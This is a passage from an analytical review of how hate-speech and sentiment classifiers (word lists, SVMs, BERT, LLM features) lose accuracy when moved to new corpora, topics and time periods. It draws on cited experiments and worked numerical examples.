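Published datasets differ in the topic, the writers, the sampling and the guidelines all at once. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) varied the topic and kept the rest as constant as they could. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, each split evenly among five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. Their search terms were mostly neutral words such as "mosque", "refugee" and "referee". Five annotators labelled each tweet as hate, offensive or normal under the same guidelines. The tweets came from many users, with an average of 1.2 tweets per user in English and 1.4 in Turkish.

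The team trained a BERT model on 18,000 tweets about one topic and tested it on 2,000 tweets about another. They divided its score by that of a model trained on the target topic and called this the recovery ratio. For example, if a model trained on politics tweets scores 0.72 on gender tweets and one trained on gender tweets scores 0.80, the recovery ratio is 90%.

In English, models trained on a different topic reached on average 96% of the performance of models trained on the test topic. In Turkish, they reached 92%. The lowest result in English was 89%, for training on politics and testing on gender, and the lowest in Turkish was 84%, for training on sports and testing on politics. A model trained on English gender tweets did slightly better on religion than the model trained on religion.

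These figures somewhat understate the loss. Toraman and colleagues used a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, and 66% of the English tweets are normal while only 7% are hate. A program that labeled every English tweet normal would have a weighted F1 of about 0.52, which is 64% of the average target performance. Measured from that baseline, the loss is about 11% rather than 4%. A model could also become much worse at finding hate with little change in its weighted F1.

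Xi and Singh (2024), in *Tad*, found larger losses under a single labelling scheme. They took posts from HateXplain, a dataset from Twitter and the social network Gab, and grouped them by whether the target was an ethnicity, a religion or a sexual orientation. A logistic regression trained and tested on posts about ethnicity had a macro-F1 of 0.60. When they trained it on posts about another kind of target, it scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on ethnicity according to their text, and 0.43 and 0.20 according to their heat map. Whichever figures are right, the loss is well above 4%. But their model used only word counts, and the training sets for religion and sexual orientation had fewer than 900 posts each. Toraman and colleagues used BERT, which is pretrained on general text, and trained it on 18,000 examples per topic. The use of macro-F1 instead of a weighted F1 may also explain part of the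 difference.

The two experiments suggest that a change of topic alone does limited damage to a large model with plenty of training data. Toraman and colleagues' corpus helps explain why. About 65% of its English sports tweets are normal, so "football" is weak evidence of abuse. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, only 5% of the mentions of the word were harmless. Both teams searched by keyword, so keyword sampling does not always produce a misleading weight. It does when the search collects the abuse on a topic without the ordinary talk about it.

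The much larger losses between published datasets therefore probably come mainly from differences in collection and definition. Toraman and colleagues held both fixed, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributes. They did test two outside models on their English tweets. A model trained on HateXplain, which has the same three classes, scored 0.77 without further training and 0.80 after training on the new tweets. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to 1.5 million Reddit messages from banned communities, had the simpler task of separating normal tweets from the rest, and scored 0.49 before training on the new tweets and 0.87 after. The HateXplain model's high score without further training fits the idea that matching definitions matter. HateBERT's low initial score is harder to interpret, because adapting a model to hateful messages is different from training it on labelled examples.

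### Changes over time and between types of text

All of Toraman and colleagues' tweets date from a period of less than fifteen months, so their results provide little evidence of how a classifier's accuracy changes as it ages. Burscher, Vliegenthart and de Vreese (2015) studied this in *Using Supervised Machine Learning to Code Policy Issues*, classifying news articles and parliamentary questions by policy issue. Huang (2017) notes in *Automated Content Analysis* that accuracy dropped strongly when the classifier labelled articles from a different period or texts that were not news.

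Policy issues are a useful comparison with harmful text because nobody disguises them to get past a moderator. Ordinary changes in vocabulary are apparently enough to lower a classifier's accuracy. For example, a health minister's name is a good sign of the topic "health" until the minister moves to another department, and a parliamentary question about hospitals uses different wording from a newspaper report about them.

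Hate speech also changes with the news. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) tested an Italian version of BERT on tweets about immigrants from successive periods. Its performance depended heavily on how close in time the training tweets were to the test tweets. Adding older data did not reliably help, so someone with a fixed labelling budget may do better to label a few recent texts than to expand an old corpus.

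Platform rules may also change the language. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *PEACE*, suggest that strict moderation leads users to express hate more subtly, for example through sarcasm, while language on lenient platforms is more explicit. If so, training data from a lenient platform will lack examples of the subtle hate that a classifier most needs to detect on a strict one.

The five corpora that Sheth and colleagues used also differ widely in their share of hateful posts, from 20% for Wikipedia comments to 57% for a mixture of Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. A logistic regression's bias term depends on the share in its training data, so the model becomes miscalibrated when the share changes. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 0.28 at 57% and −1.39 at 20%. If nothing else differed between these two corpora, a model trained on the mixture would score every Wikipedia comment about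 1.7 too high in log-odds. Lowering the bias easily repairs this part of the loss, but it requires knowing the share of harmful texts in the target corpus.

### A theoretical limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a general upper limit on target error in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In words, a classifier's error on the target corpus is at most its error on the source corpus, plus a measure of how differently the texts are distributed, plus the error that no single classifier could avoid on the two corpora. Leaving out the terms for limited sample size, the formula is

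ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, and ε_S and ε_T are the shares of source and target texts that it labels wrongly. Two classifiers of the same type as h may disagree on different shares of the source and target texts, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between those shares for any such pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier of that type can achieve.

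In the football example, suppose one classifier flags posts with a slur and another flags posts with a slur or the word "football". They disagree on at most 90 of the 16,165 Waseem and Hovy tweets, or 0.6%. On a football forum where half the posts mention football and contain no slur, they disagree on 50%. The middle term is at least the difference between these two rates, or 0.49. If the source error is 0.20, the formula's upper limit on target error is therefore at least 69%, even when λ is zero.

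That is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be tiny. Comments on Wikipedia talk pages look very different from tweets, yet the classifier trained on them lost only 0.01 on the Founta tweets. With flexible models such as BERT, the middle term can be so large that the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

A practitioner can estimate the middle term from unlabelled texts, but estimating λ requires labels from the target corpus. Concept shift enters the formula through λ, so someone who checked only the texts would see no risk in two corpora with identical texts but conflicting definitions. Like accuracy, the formula counts errors over all texts, so when harmful texts are rare, a classifier could have a very low upper bound on its error and still find no hate speech.

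## Why does a dictionary lose accuracy on a new corpus?

A hand-made dictionary's accuracy changes from one corpus to another because its entries and weights stay the same while both abusive and ordinary writers use different words. It does avoid the main problem of trained models, since it has no weight for a word like "football" unless somebody gives it one.

A dictionary can lose accuracy on a new corpus through lower coverage or higher ambiguity. Coverage is the share of harmful texts that contain at least one listed word, and ambiguity is the share of harmless texts that do. If the dictionary flags every text with a match, coverage equals recall and ambiguity equals the false positive rate. These two rates and the share of harmful texts in the corpus determine precision. If the dictionary instead adds up word weights and applies a threshold, some texts with a match will go unflagged,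 so coverage and ambiguity are upper limits on recall and the false positive rate.

### One word list on two corpora

Suppose someone compiles a list of four words for the comment section of a political news site and then uses it on a forum for tenants and landlords. Each corpus has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are harmful under the same rules. The table shows how many comments contain each word, assuming for simplicity that no comment contains more than one of the words.

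| | News site, harmful | News site, harmless | Housing forum, harmful | Housing forum, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 250 | 40 | 150 | 30 |
| "scum" | 150 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| "vermin" | 100 | 5 | 20 | 500 |
| "trash" | 100 | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| Any listed word | 600 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 1,350 of 9,000 |

From the news site to the housing forum, coverage falls from 60% to 25%, ambiguity rises from 1% to 15%, and precision falls from 87% to 16%. Coverage is lower because people on the forum insult each other with words such as "slumlord" and "freeloader", which are not on the list. Ambiguity is higher because tenants use listed words literally when they complain about vermin in the kitchen and trash in the hallway.

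Precision would have fallen to 74% if only coverage had changed, and to 31% if only ambiguity had changed. Ambiguity therefore accounts for most of the lost precision here, while the drop in recall comes entirely from coverage.

Ambiguity is also easier to fix. Anyone who reads a few dozen flagged comments will notice that "vermin" and "trash" are ambiguous. Deleting both words raises precision to 79% but lowers coverage from 25% to 19%. Finding the missing insults takes more work, because they are in the 8,400 comments that the list did not flag, only 750 of which are harmful.

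### Ambiguous words

The best-known measurement of ambiguity comes from finance, where researchers had judged the tone of company documents with a list of negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied that list to 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008, and found that 73.8% of the matches were words that are not typically negative in a financial context. The list includes "tax", "cost" and "liability", which are ordinary accounting terms, and "vice", which usually refers to a vice-president.

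The 73.8% is a share of occurrences in the reports, not of entries on the list. The list has 4,187 words, including inflected forms, but seven of them ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") produced more than a quarter of all matches. Of the seven, Loughran and McDonald consider only "loss" negative in finance.

Words like "tax" appear in nearly every report, so they mostly add noise. Other words create a bias against particular industries. "Mine" made up over 25% of the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, and "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word in the reports of pharmaceutical companies. A researcher who used this list to compare industries would partly be measuring what the companies do.

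Loughran and McDonald repaired much of the damage without changing the list. They dampened the count of each word and multiplied it by log(N/df), where N is the number of reports and df is the number that contain the word. This factor is about 0.1 for a word that appears in 90% of reports and 4.6 for a word that appears in 1%. With these weights, the Harvard list and a list they had made for finance generally produced similar results. This worked because the worst entries were very common words. It would not help with a rare ambiguous word, and it would reduce the weight of a slur that is common in the target corpus.

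Public lists of abusive words have similar problems. Wiegand and colleagues found "pancake" and "Pepsi" in Hatebase, and "bag", "Tim" and "yellow" in two other lists. On its website, Hatebase calls vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" and leaves the analysis of context for later. *HALTT* pools nine public lists and removes plurals, very short words and words without a usable Wiktionary entry, which leaves 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of them, or 37%, have both a derogatory and a neutral sense in Wiktionary.

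Some communities use the neutral sense more often than others. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark et al., 2016) estimated word sentiment separately for 250 Reddit communities and found large differences. For example, "soft" has a very different sentiment among sports fans than among people who discuss toy animals.

A dictionary also flags a larger share of harmless texts when the texts are longer, even if words are used in the same way. Suppose one in every 2,000 words of harmless text is on the list, and the matches are spread at random. If a single match is enough to flag a text, the dictionary will flag about 1% of harmless 20-word tweets and 22% of harmless 500-word news articles. Dividing the number of matches by the number of words in the text reduces this problem.

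### Abuse without a listed word

Coverage varies just as widely. In the comparison of six English datasets, the same lexicon matched 77% of the abusive posts in one dataset and only 33% in another.

Much of the abuse that a dictionary misses is implicit, meaning it contains no abusive words. Wiegand and colleagues quote a tweet whose author would rather brush his teeth with sandpaper than watch football with a girl. Adding "sandpaper" or "girl" to the dictionary would make it more ambiguous and hardly improve its coverage, since other sexist jokes use different words.

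People who want to get past a filter change letters or insert symbols in listed words, so a program that looks for exact matches misses them. Wiegand and colleagues noticed that writers tend to disguise abusive nouns but not the adjectives in front of them, probably because words like "sneaky" and "slimy" seem less offensive. Most existing lists consist overwhelmingly of nouns, but about 31% of the abusive words in their list are adjectives, which can partly make up for nouns that the list misses.

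A dictionary also misses insults coined after it was compiled. A list from 2015 could not have included "Remoaner", a blend of "moan" and "remainer" for people who complain about the result of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Sources that volunteers keep updating can help. Wiktionary contained 97% of the abusive words that Wiegand and colleagues had collected, compared with 87% for WordNet, a dictionary database that linguists maintain.

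### Words that change over time

Old words can also acquire abusive meanings. *HALTT* gives "snowflake" and "ratchet" as examples of words that became insults but kept their everyday meanings. Omitting "snowflake" from a word list lowers coverage, but including it means flagging posts about the weather.

A word's sentiment can also weaken over time. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* (Zheng, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tracked the words on Loughran and McDonald's finance list in annual reports and financial news from 1997 to 2018 and in conference calls from 2003 to 2018. It used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. An algorithm learns each word's vector from the words that appear near it, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors.

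Zheng and colleagues trained a separate set of embeddings for each year and each type of text. They calculated a word's intensity as its similarity to the average word in its own group, positive or negative, minus its similarity to the average word in the opposite group. For example, a negative word with a similarity of 0.6 to the average negative word and 0.2 to the average positive word has an intensity of 0.4. If the similarities later become 0.5 and 0.3, its intensity halves to 0.2.

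The negative words became less negative in annual reports than in conference calls or news, while the positive words showed no such difference. Over the same period, the share of negative words in annual reports rose by 85%, and the share of sentences mixing positive and negative words rose by 103%. A simple count would therefore make the reports seem much gloomier, although the typical negative word had become less negative. When Zheng and colleagues used the list to predict stock returns, earnings and fraud, only the high-intensity negative words had a statistically significant relationship with the outcomes.

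Their explanation is that managers choose their words strategically in annual reports, where they have time to prepare, and soften bad news by putting positive words next to it. Loughran and McDonald had foreseen something similar and made their list long so that managers would find it harder to avoid its words.

The evidence that the list itself changed how managers write is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that the negative words in annual reports lost intensity relative to the other texts after 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published the list. They also found a loss relative to news after 2002, when a new law required companies to disclose more risks. But both tests replaced the yearly trend with a before-and-after comparison, so a steady decline from 1997 to 2018 would have produced the same result for either date.

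### Thirty-seven scores for the same news

The choice of dictionary can change a study's conclusions. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries* with 2,246,177 articles, the entire output of the *New York Times* from June 1980 to January 2006. They calculated 37 scores from eight popular dictionaries and tested whether unusually positive or negative news, as measured by each score, helped predict unusually high or low approval ratings for the US president.

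Nine of the 37 scores passed the usual test of statistical significance, so a researcher could have reported either a significant or a nonsignificant result by choosing the right dictionary. The scores were also typically almost uncorrelated with each other, with a median correlation of 0.016 between pairs.

Where scores did agree, article length was often the reason. The positive and negative scores from the General Inquirer, which uses the Harvard word lists, had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. Both were raw counts, and a long article contains more words of every kind. Article length alone also predicted presidential approval. Six of the nine significant scores were not adjusted for length, and after Chan and colleagues divided those six by article length, only one remained significant. That score came from a dictionary of moral language, and most of the words it counted were about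 war and attack. The score probably measured how much the newspaper wrote about conflict, which can itself affect a president's popularity.

The experiment does not show which of the scores was right, because Chan and colleagues had no human labels to compare them with. They make four recommendations:

1. Choose a dictionary made for the task, and check its entries for words that indicate a topic instead of a tone.
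2. Validate the dictionary again on the domain under study, and publish the results.
3. Use scores that adjust for text length, and check whether length still affects the results.
4. Do not test the same hypothesis with several dictionaries. With enough of them, one will probably give a significant result by chance.

One sentiment dictionary lists "trump" as a positive word, as in a card game. The program that applies it ignores capitalization, so it rates "Trump is bad" as neutral but "Hillary is bad" as negative. Reading the word list might reveal this problem, and a test on recent political news almost certainly would.

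### Adapting a dictionary to a new domain

Researchers can also adapt a dictionary instead of replacing it, as Loughran and McDonald did by hand. They reviewed every word that occurs in at least 5% of the annual reports and judged how companies most likely use it. Their list of 2,337 negative words shares about half its entries with the Harvard list and adds others such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". When they sorted companies by the share of negative words in their reports, stock returns around the filing date showed a strong pattern with the new list and none with the Harvard list.

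This method requires experts to judge thousands of words, but nobody has to label any reports. The experts can misjudge words, though. Sedinkina, Breitkopf and Schütze (2020), in *Automatic Domain Adaptation Outperforms Manual Domain Adaptation for Predicting Financial Outcomes*, give the example of "god", which most people would call positive but which usually appears in annual reports as part of "act of God", in discussions of disasters. Sedinkina et al. recommend showing people each word in sentences from the target corpus before asking them to judge it.

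Sedinkina and colleagues' own method needs no new human judgements. They learned word embeddings from 60,432 annual reports and trained a supervised classifier to predict a word's Harvard label from its embedding. They then relabelled each word using a version of the classifier trained without that word's label. If "tax" has a negative label but appears in the same contexts as neutral words, the classifier will tend to label it neutral. They kept only words whose predicted probability of being negative was above 0.8. This left 338 words, including 74 that are not labelled negative in the Harvard list, such as "compromise" and "god".

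The short list predicted financial outcomes better than the handmade one. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of listed words was associated with a stock return 0.23 percentage points lower in the days after filing, compared with 0.08 points lower for Loughran and McDonald's negative words. But the models with either list explained only about 1% of the variation in returns. The test measures which words predict returns, and these need not be the words that readers find negative.

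Sedinkina and colleagues also tried to improve the handmade list. The version they used had 2,355 negative words. Relabelling the words to reduce ambiguity cut the list to 1,205 and raised the effect on returns from 0.08 to 0.11 points. They tried to extend coverage with a separate list of 2,340 new words, but it had no significant effect.

Hamilton and colleagues' method needs even fewer labels. It starts with ten clearly positive and ten clearly negative words and links every word to those with the most similar vectors. It then simulates random walks along these links and gives a negative score to words that are easier to reach from the negative starting words. In finance, embeddings built from about 20 million words of company filings were enough for the method to separate the positive and negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list with an AUC of 0.92.

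That test left out neutral words. When the method also had to recognise those, its F1 fell to 0.63, even though it was given the expected number of neutral words. Keeping "tax" off a list of negative words requires telling neutral words from negative ones. This weakness may explain why Sedinkina and colleagues found no significant relationship between stock returns and the negative words that Hamilton and colleagues' method had produced. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) addresses the narrower problem of finding and correcting words on an existing list that switch between positive and negative in a new domain.

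For building a list of abusive words, 1,650 labelled words were more useful to Wiegand and colleagues than 115,643 labelled Wikipedia comments. They asked five people to judge each word, most of which were negative, and counted a word as abusive if at least four agreed. They then trained a classifier on these judgements to find abusive words in a larger vocabulary, and its F1 was 0.82. When they used the labelled comments to identify abusive words instead, the best F1 was 0.66.

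| Method | Human labels | Unlabelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual adaptation (Loughran and McDonald) | Expert judgements of all common words | Target corpus, to find the common words |
| Relabelling an old list (Sedinkina and colleagues) | None beyond the old list | 60,432 reports from the target domain |
| Starting words (Hamilton and colleagues) | Ten positive and ten negative words | About 20 million words from the target domain |
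| Classifier for abusive words (Wiegand and colleagues) | Five judgements for each of 1,650 words | Large general corpora |

The automatic methods have limits that matter more for abuse than for finance. Relabelling works only if most of the old labels still hold in the new domain. Small forums may not produce enough text to learn good embeddings. The embeddings in these experiments also give each word a single vector, so on a forum where people discuss both the weather and politics, the vector for "snowflake" would mix the two meanings. Adding or removing words also won't enable a dictionary to catch the tweet about sandpaper.

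## Which transfers better when both are tested on a new corpus?

Dictionaries and supervised classifiers both lose accuracy on a new corpus, but by different amounts. In a 2018 test, researchers trained on one labelled dataset and tested on another, and a carefully built list of abusive words beat three supervised classifiers. None of the three was a pretrained language model like BERT, and later tests with such models have had more mixed results.

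### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wiegand and colleagues ran the 2018 test with a word list they had built for it. Of the 1,650 words their raters judged, 551 counted as abusive. To get a longer list without paying for more judgements, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, to separate those 551 words from the other 1,099.

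The SVM used many kinds of information about each word. One was how often a noun followed phrases like "called me a" on Twitter, which the team searched for two weeks. The ten most frequent nouns were all insults, whereas the same search in a large collection of web pages also turned up "hero", "saint" and "genius". Another feature was whether a word expresses the speaker's opinion, as "ugly" does, or describes the feelings of someone in the sentence, as "disappointed" does. About a third of the opinion words were abusive, compared with a tenth of the others. Dictionary definitions and word embeddings helped too. The SVM then classified 2,989 of the negative words in Wiktionary as abusive.

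They tested this expanded list on four datasets: the Razavi posts, the Warner posts, the Waseem and Hovy tweets and 115,643 Wikipedia comments. The share of abusive posts ranges from 12% in the Wikipedia comments to 35% in the tweets. They trained each classifier on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other three, for twelve tests per classifier. For the word lists, they trained an SVM that used only the listed words in a post as features. They compared it with three other classifiers: FastText, a recurrent neural network (which processes the words in order) and an SVM with a broader set of features, including word and character sequences, embeddings and some grammatical information.

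Wiegand and colleagues give a macro-F1 for each test set. The table shows averages over the four sets, calculated from their figures.

| Classifier | Words on the list | Tested on its own corpus | Tested on another corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-rich SVM | – | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| FastText | – | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent neural network | – | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Expanded list | 2,989 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| List expanded with embeddings alone | 2,989 | – | 0.63 |
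| Base list | 551 | – | 0.58 |
| Ottawa list | 1,746 | – | 0.54 |
| Wiktionary's derogatory terms | 1,609 | – | 0.48 |
| Hatebase | 430 | – | 0.45 |
| Calling every post harmless | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The feature-rich SVM was the most accurate classifier on its own corpus, but its score fell by 0.26 on the others. The expanded list started much lower but fell by only 0.03, so it scored 0.09 higher than the feature-rich SVM on the new corpora. Calling every post harmless scores 0.44. On a new corpus, the feature-rich SVM kept about 36% of its advantage over that baseline, while the expanded list kept 88%. The expanded list beat all three supervised classifiers in ten of the twelve runs.

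Wiegand and colleagues attribute the result to topic words such as "football". Leaving these words out makes the list less accurate on the source corpus, where they help, but protects its accuracy on other corpora.

Only the two expanded word lists clearly beat the supervised classifiers. The base list only matched them, and Hatebase was barely better than calling everything harmless. Length doesn't explain the ranking, because the base list beat two lists about three times as long. Four out of five raters had to agree on a word before it was added to the base list, which kept out most of the ambiguous words that weaken the public lists.

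### Where the word list's lead comes from

The expanded list's lead over the feature-rich SVM depends heavily on which corpora are involved. Two of the four datasets (Warner, and Waseem and Hovy) have topic-based samples. In the two runs between the other datasets, Razavi and Wikipedia, the list averaged 0.74 and the SVM 0.73. In the other ten runs, the list averaged 0.66 and the SVM 0.55.

Two runs are limited evidence, but they fit the later finding that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments transferred well to the Founta tweets, which were sampled almost at random. A supervised classifier may therefore not need a word list if the training and target corpora both cover a good mix of topics. There is more reason to prefer the list when the only usable corpus was collected by topic.

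The two corpora collected by topic also contain more implicit abuse. To see how much this matters, Wiegand and colleagues asked raters to mark the abusive words in these corpora's abusive posts. The raters did not see the lexicon. Wiegand and colleagues then repeated the tests without the abusive posts in which the raters had marked no words.

| Test corpus | Feature-rich SVM, all abuse | Expanded list, all abuse | Feature-rich SVM, explicit abuse | Expanded list, explicit abuse |
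|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Both classifiers improved, but the list's lead roughly doubled on each corpus. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that classifiers can reliably detect only explicit abuse on a new corpus. A moderator can't remove the implicit abuse beforehand, so the scores for all abuse are the realistic ones. On a forum where most of the abuse is implicit, both classifiers will miss a lot of it, which matters more than the choice between them.

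### What the lists owed to training labels

All of these word lists needed labelled posts. For most of them, the SVM's only input was the frequency of listed words in a post, and it learned from the source corpus how high that frequency had to be for the post to count as abusive. That cut-off can be wrong for a new corpus even when the listed words still indicate abuse there.

Suppose a list matches 60% of abusive posts and 10% of harmless ones. In a corpus where 35% of posts are abusive, 76% of the matching posts are abusive, so a classifier that minimizes errors will flag them. In a corpus where 12% are abusive, only about 45% of the matching posts are abusive, so the classifier will flag nothing. The list then looks useless, even though it still matches the same share of abusive and harmless posts.

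This seems to have happened repeatedly. In nine of Hatebase's twelve runs, and in all three runs that trained the base list on Wikipedia comments, the score is exactly that of calling every post harmless. Part of the base list's mediocre average therefore comes from the training step. The expanded list did not have this problem. Its words were ranked by how confidently the earlier SVM had called them abusive, and its own SVM received those ranks, so it could treat strong and weak insults differently. Some of the gain from expanding the list may come from the ranks rather than from the extra words.

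The results also hint at how well a list would do with no labelled posts. Wiegand and colleagues trained the base list's SVM once on the Razavi posts and once on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and the two versions had identical scores on both of the remaining corpora. They had evidently learned the same cut-off, most likely a single listed word. If so, flagging any post that contains one of the 551 listed words has an average macro-F1 of about 0.65 over the four corpora, well above the 0.58 of the best supervised classifiers. But this is an inference from the matching scores, since the team did not test the rule itself.

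An earlier experiment on sentiment did test a dictionary without any training labels. Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso (2016), in *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis*, combined an off-the-shelf list of positive and negative words with grammatical rules. One of their examples is "He is not very handsome, but he has something that I really like." The list scores "handsome" at 4 and "like" at 1, so a plain dictionary gives the sentence a 5. The rules raise "handsome" to 5 because of "very", subtract 4 because of "not", then take off a quarter because the clause comes before "but", which leaves 0.75. They also raise "like" to 1.15 because of "really", so the total is 1.90, which is still positive but much weaker than 5.

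They compared this system with a neural network that Socher and colleagues had trained on sentences from movie reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent. About half the reviews in each corpus are positive, so guessing would score about 50%.

| | Single sentences from movie reviews (the network's own corpus) | Long movie reviews | Long reviews of hotels, computers, music and more |
|---|---|---|---|
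| Neural network | 85.4 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Dictionary alone | 73.8 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Dictionary with grammar rules | 75.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

As with abuse, the supervised model won easily on its own corpus and lost on the others, this time to a dictionary that needed no labelled texts. Most of the dictionary's lead came from its grammar rules, and the word list alone won by only 3 or 4 points.

A change of topic is probably not the main reason for the network's losses, because the network did almost as badly on long movie reviews as on reviews of other things. The network classifies one sentence at a time, so Vilares and colleagues labeled each long review by whether it had more positive or negative sentences, counting strong opinions double. A model trained on whole reviews might have lost much less. The dictionary also had an easier task than a list of abusive words would, since reviewers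 seldom disguise their words.

### Does the result hold for BERT?

In one study, BERT did worse on new datasets, even though its pretraining on general language might be expected to make it depend less on the quirks of any one dataset. Hong and Gauch (2023), in *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*, trained BERT on each of six datasets and tested every version on all six. The six include the Founta tweets, the Razavi posts, and the Waseem and Hovy tweets used in the earlier tests. Average F1 for the harmful class was 0.87 when BERT was tested on the dataset it was trained on and 0.65 when it was tested on another.

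That is a large loss, and 0.65 is a low score in this test. Hong and Gauch balanced the datasets so that half the texts were harmful, and on such data a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. BERT scored below that in 18 of the 30 runs on another dataset. It may still have learned something useful, because a badly placed threshold can ruin F1 even when the model ranks the texts fairly well. But a user without labels from the target corpus can't tell where to move the threshold.

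The choice of training data affected BERT in much the same way as older models. BERT transferred worst when trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, with an average of 0.55, and best when trained on the Razavi posts, with an average of 0.72, although that version had fewer than 1,000 training texts. Hong and Gauch also trained BERT to recognise hate speech and, at the same time, emotions in Reddit comments. The better of two versions raised the average on other datasets by 0.02 to 0.06, which recovers only a small part of the performance lost in transfer.

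They did not test a dictionary, and their scores are not comparable with the macro-F1 in the 2018 test. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) compared word lists with fine-tuned language models (pretrained models trained further on labelled examples). Across domains, a simple method using off-the-shelf lists performed best, although the language models did better within a single domain. On new texts, the language models found fewer of the explicitly toxic words than the lists did and produced false positives of their own.

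This comes closest to repeating the 2018 result with pretrained models, but the task was different. Schouten and colleagues had the programs mark the toxic words within a text instead of labelling the whole text. That task suits a word list because it doesn't require judging whether a post containing a toxic word is abusive. The result is good evidence that fine-tuned models can miss obvious insults on a new corpus, but weaker evidence that a word list would be the better moderator.

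### Combining rules with BERT

If a list catches insults that a model misses, using both might work better than using either alone. In *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods* (2022), Gémes, Kovács and Recski tested this on five sets of English and German social media posts. They wrote separate rules for each set, using software that suggests patterns typical of offensive posts.

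The most productive rules are single words, mostly insults and profanities, so each set of rules is largely a dictionary. Other rules add a condition to handle ambiguous words. In the English posts from 2021, for example, the word "shame" appears in more than 200 offensive posts and 43 harmless ones. A rule that requires the shame to be directed at someone or something from a short list, which includes "media", "party" and "you", matches 103 offensive posts and 8 harmless ones. The added condition removes most of the false alarms but also about half of the correct flags.

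The table gives macro-F1. In the last column, a post counts as offensive if either the rules or the BERT model from the other language flags it.

| Test set | Rules | BERT trained on the matching dataset | BERT trained on the other language | Rules plus BERT from the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GermEval 2021 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| German, HASOC 2020 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
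| English, HASOC 2019 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| English, HASOC 2020 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| English, HASOC 2021 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The rules beat the BERT model from the other language on every test set. Adding the rules to that model always helped, sometimes a great deal. On the German HASOC posts, for instance, they raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 57% to 62%. Adding BERT to the rules changed little. The rules were precise on most test sets but missed many posts, with recall between 10% and 75%.

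However, Gémes and colleagues wrote each set of rules from labelled posts in the target's own training data. The BERT model from the other language had no such labels and had to transfer across languages as well as datasets. A fairer comparison is with a BERT model trained on the other German dataset, which also had no target labels. It did as well as the rules, scoring 0.60 on GermEval, compared with 0.59 for the rules, and 0.73 on HASOC, the same as the rules.

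Someone who already has labelled posts from the target corpus would do better to train BERT on them, since BERT trained on matching data beat the rules on all five test sets. The rules are still useful to people who need to explain every decision. Gémes and colleagues suggest that a moderator might prefer them on data like the English posts from 2020, where the rules found 75% of the offensive posts and 95% of their flags were correct.

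The type of error can also depend on which dataset a model is trained on, as the two German datasets show. The BERT model trained on HASOC found only 11% of the offensive comments in GermEval 2021. The one trained on GermEval found 91% of the offensive posts in HASOC, but fewer than half of the posts it flagged were offensive. This is probably because GermEval uses a broader definition, which includes sarcasm and accusations of lying. Combining classifiers so that either can flag a post may reduce missed posts but increases false positives.

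### Does it hold for larger language models?

Two studies tested larger language models across hate speech datasets, with very different results. In the first, *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Vicuna, to turn texts into numerical features. They then trained a small classifier on 2,000 texts from one dataset and tested it on another. Across nine datasets, the best combination for each test set had an F1 between 0.95 and 1, which, if correct, would mean that domain shift is hardly a problem.

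The scores are probably wrong. Nasir and colleagues report that reviewers found them implausibly high and worried that the training and test texts overlapped. The team could not reproduce the results three months later, which it attributes to software updates. Some of the language models had also been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets, including the supposedly new one. The models may also have seen some of the public datasets during pretraining.

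The error examples are more informative than the scores. The classifiers missed sarcasm and indirect hostility, as expected, but also posts containing common slurs, especially when trained on Reddit and tested on Gab. Nasir and colleagues suggest that classifiers are more likely to miss slurs that are normal in a community. A word list would have caught some of these posts, which is consistent with Schouten and colleagues' findings on marking toxic words.

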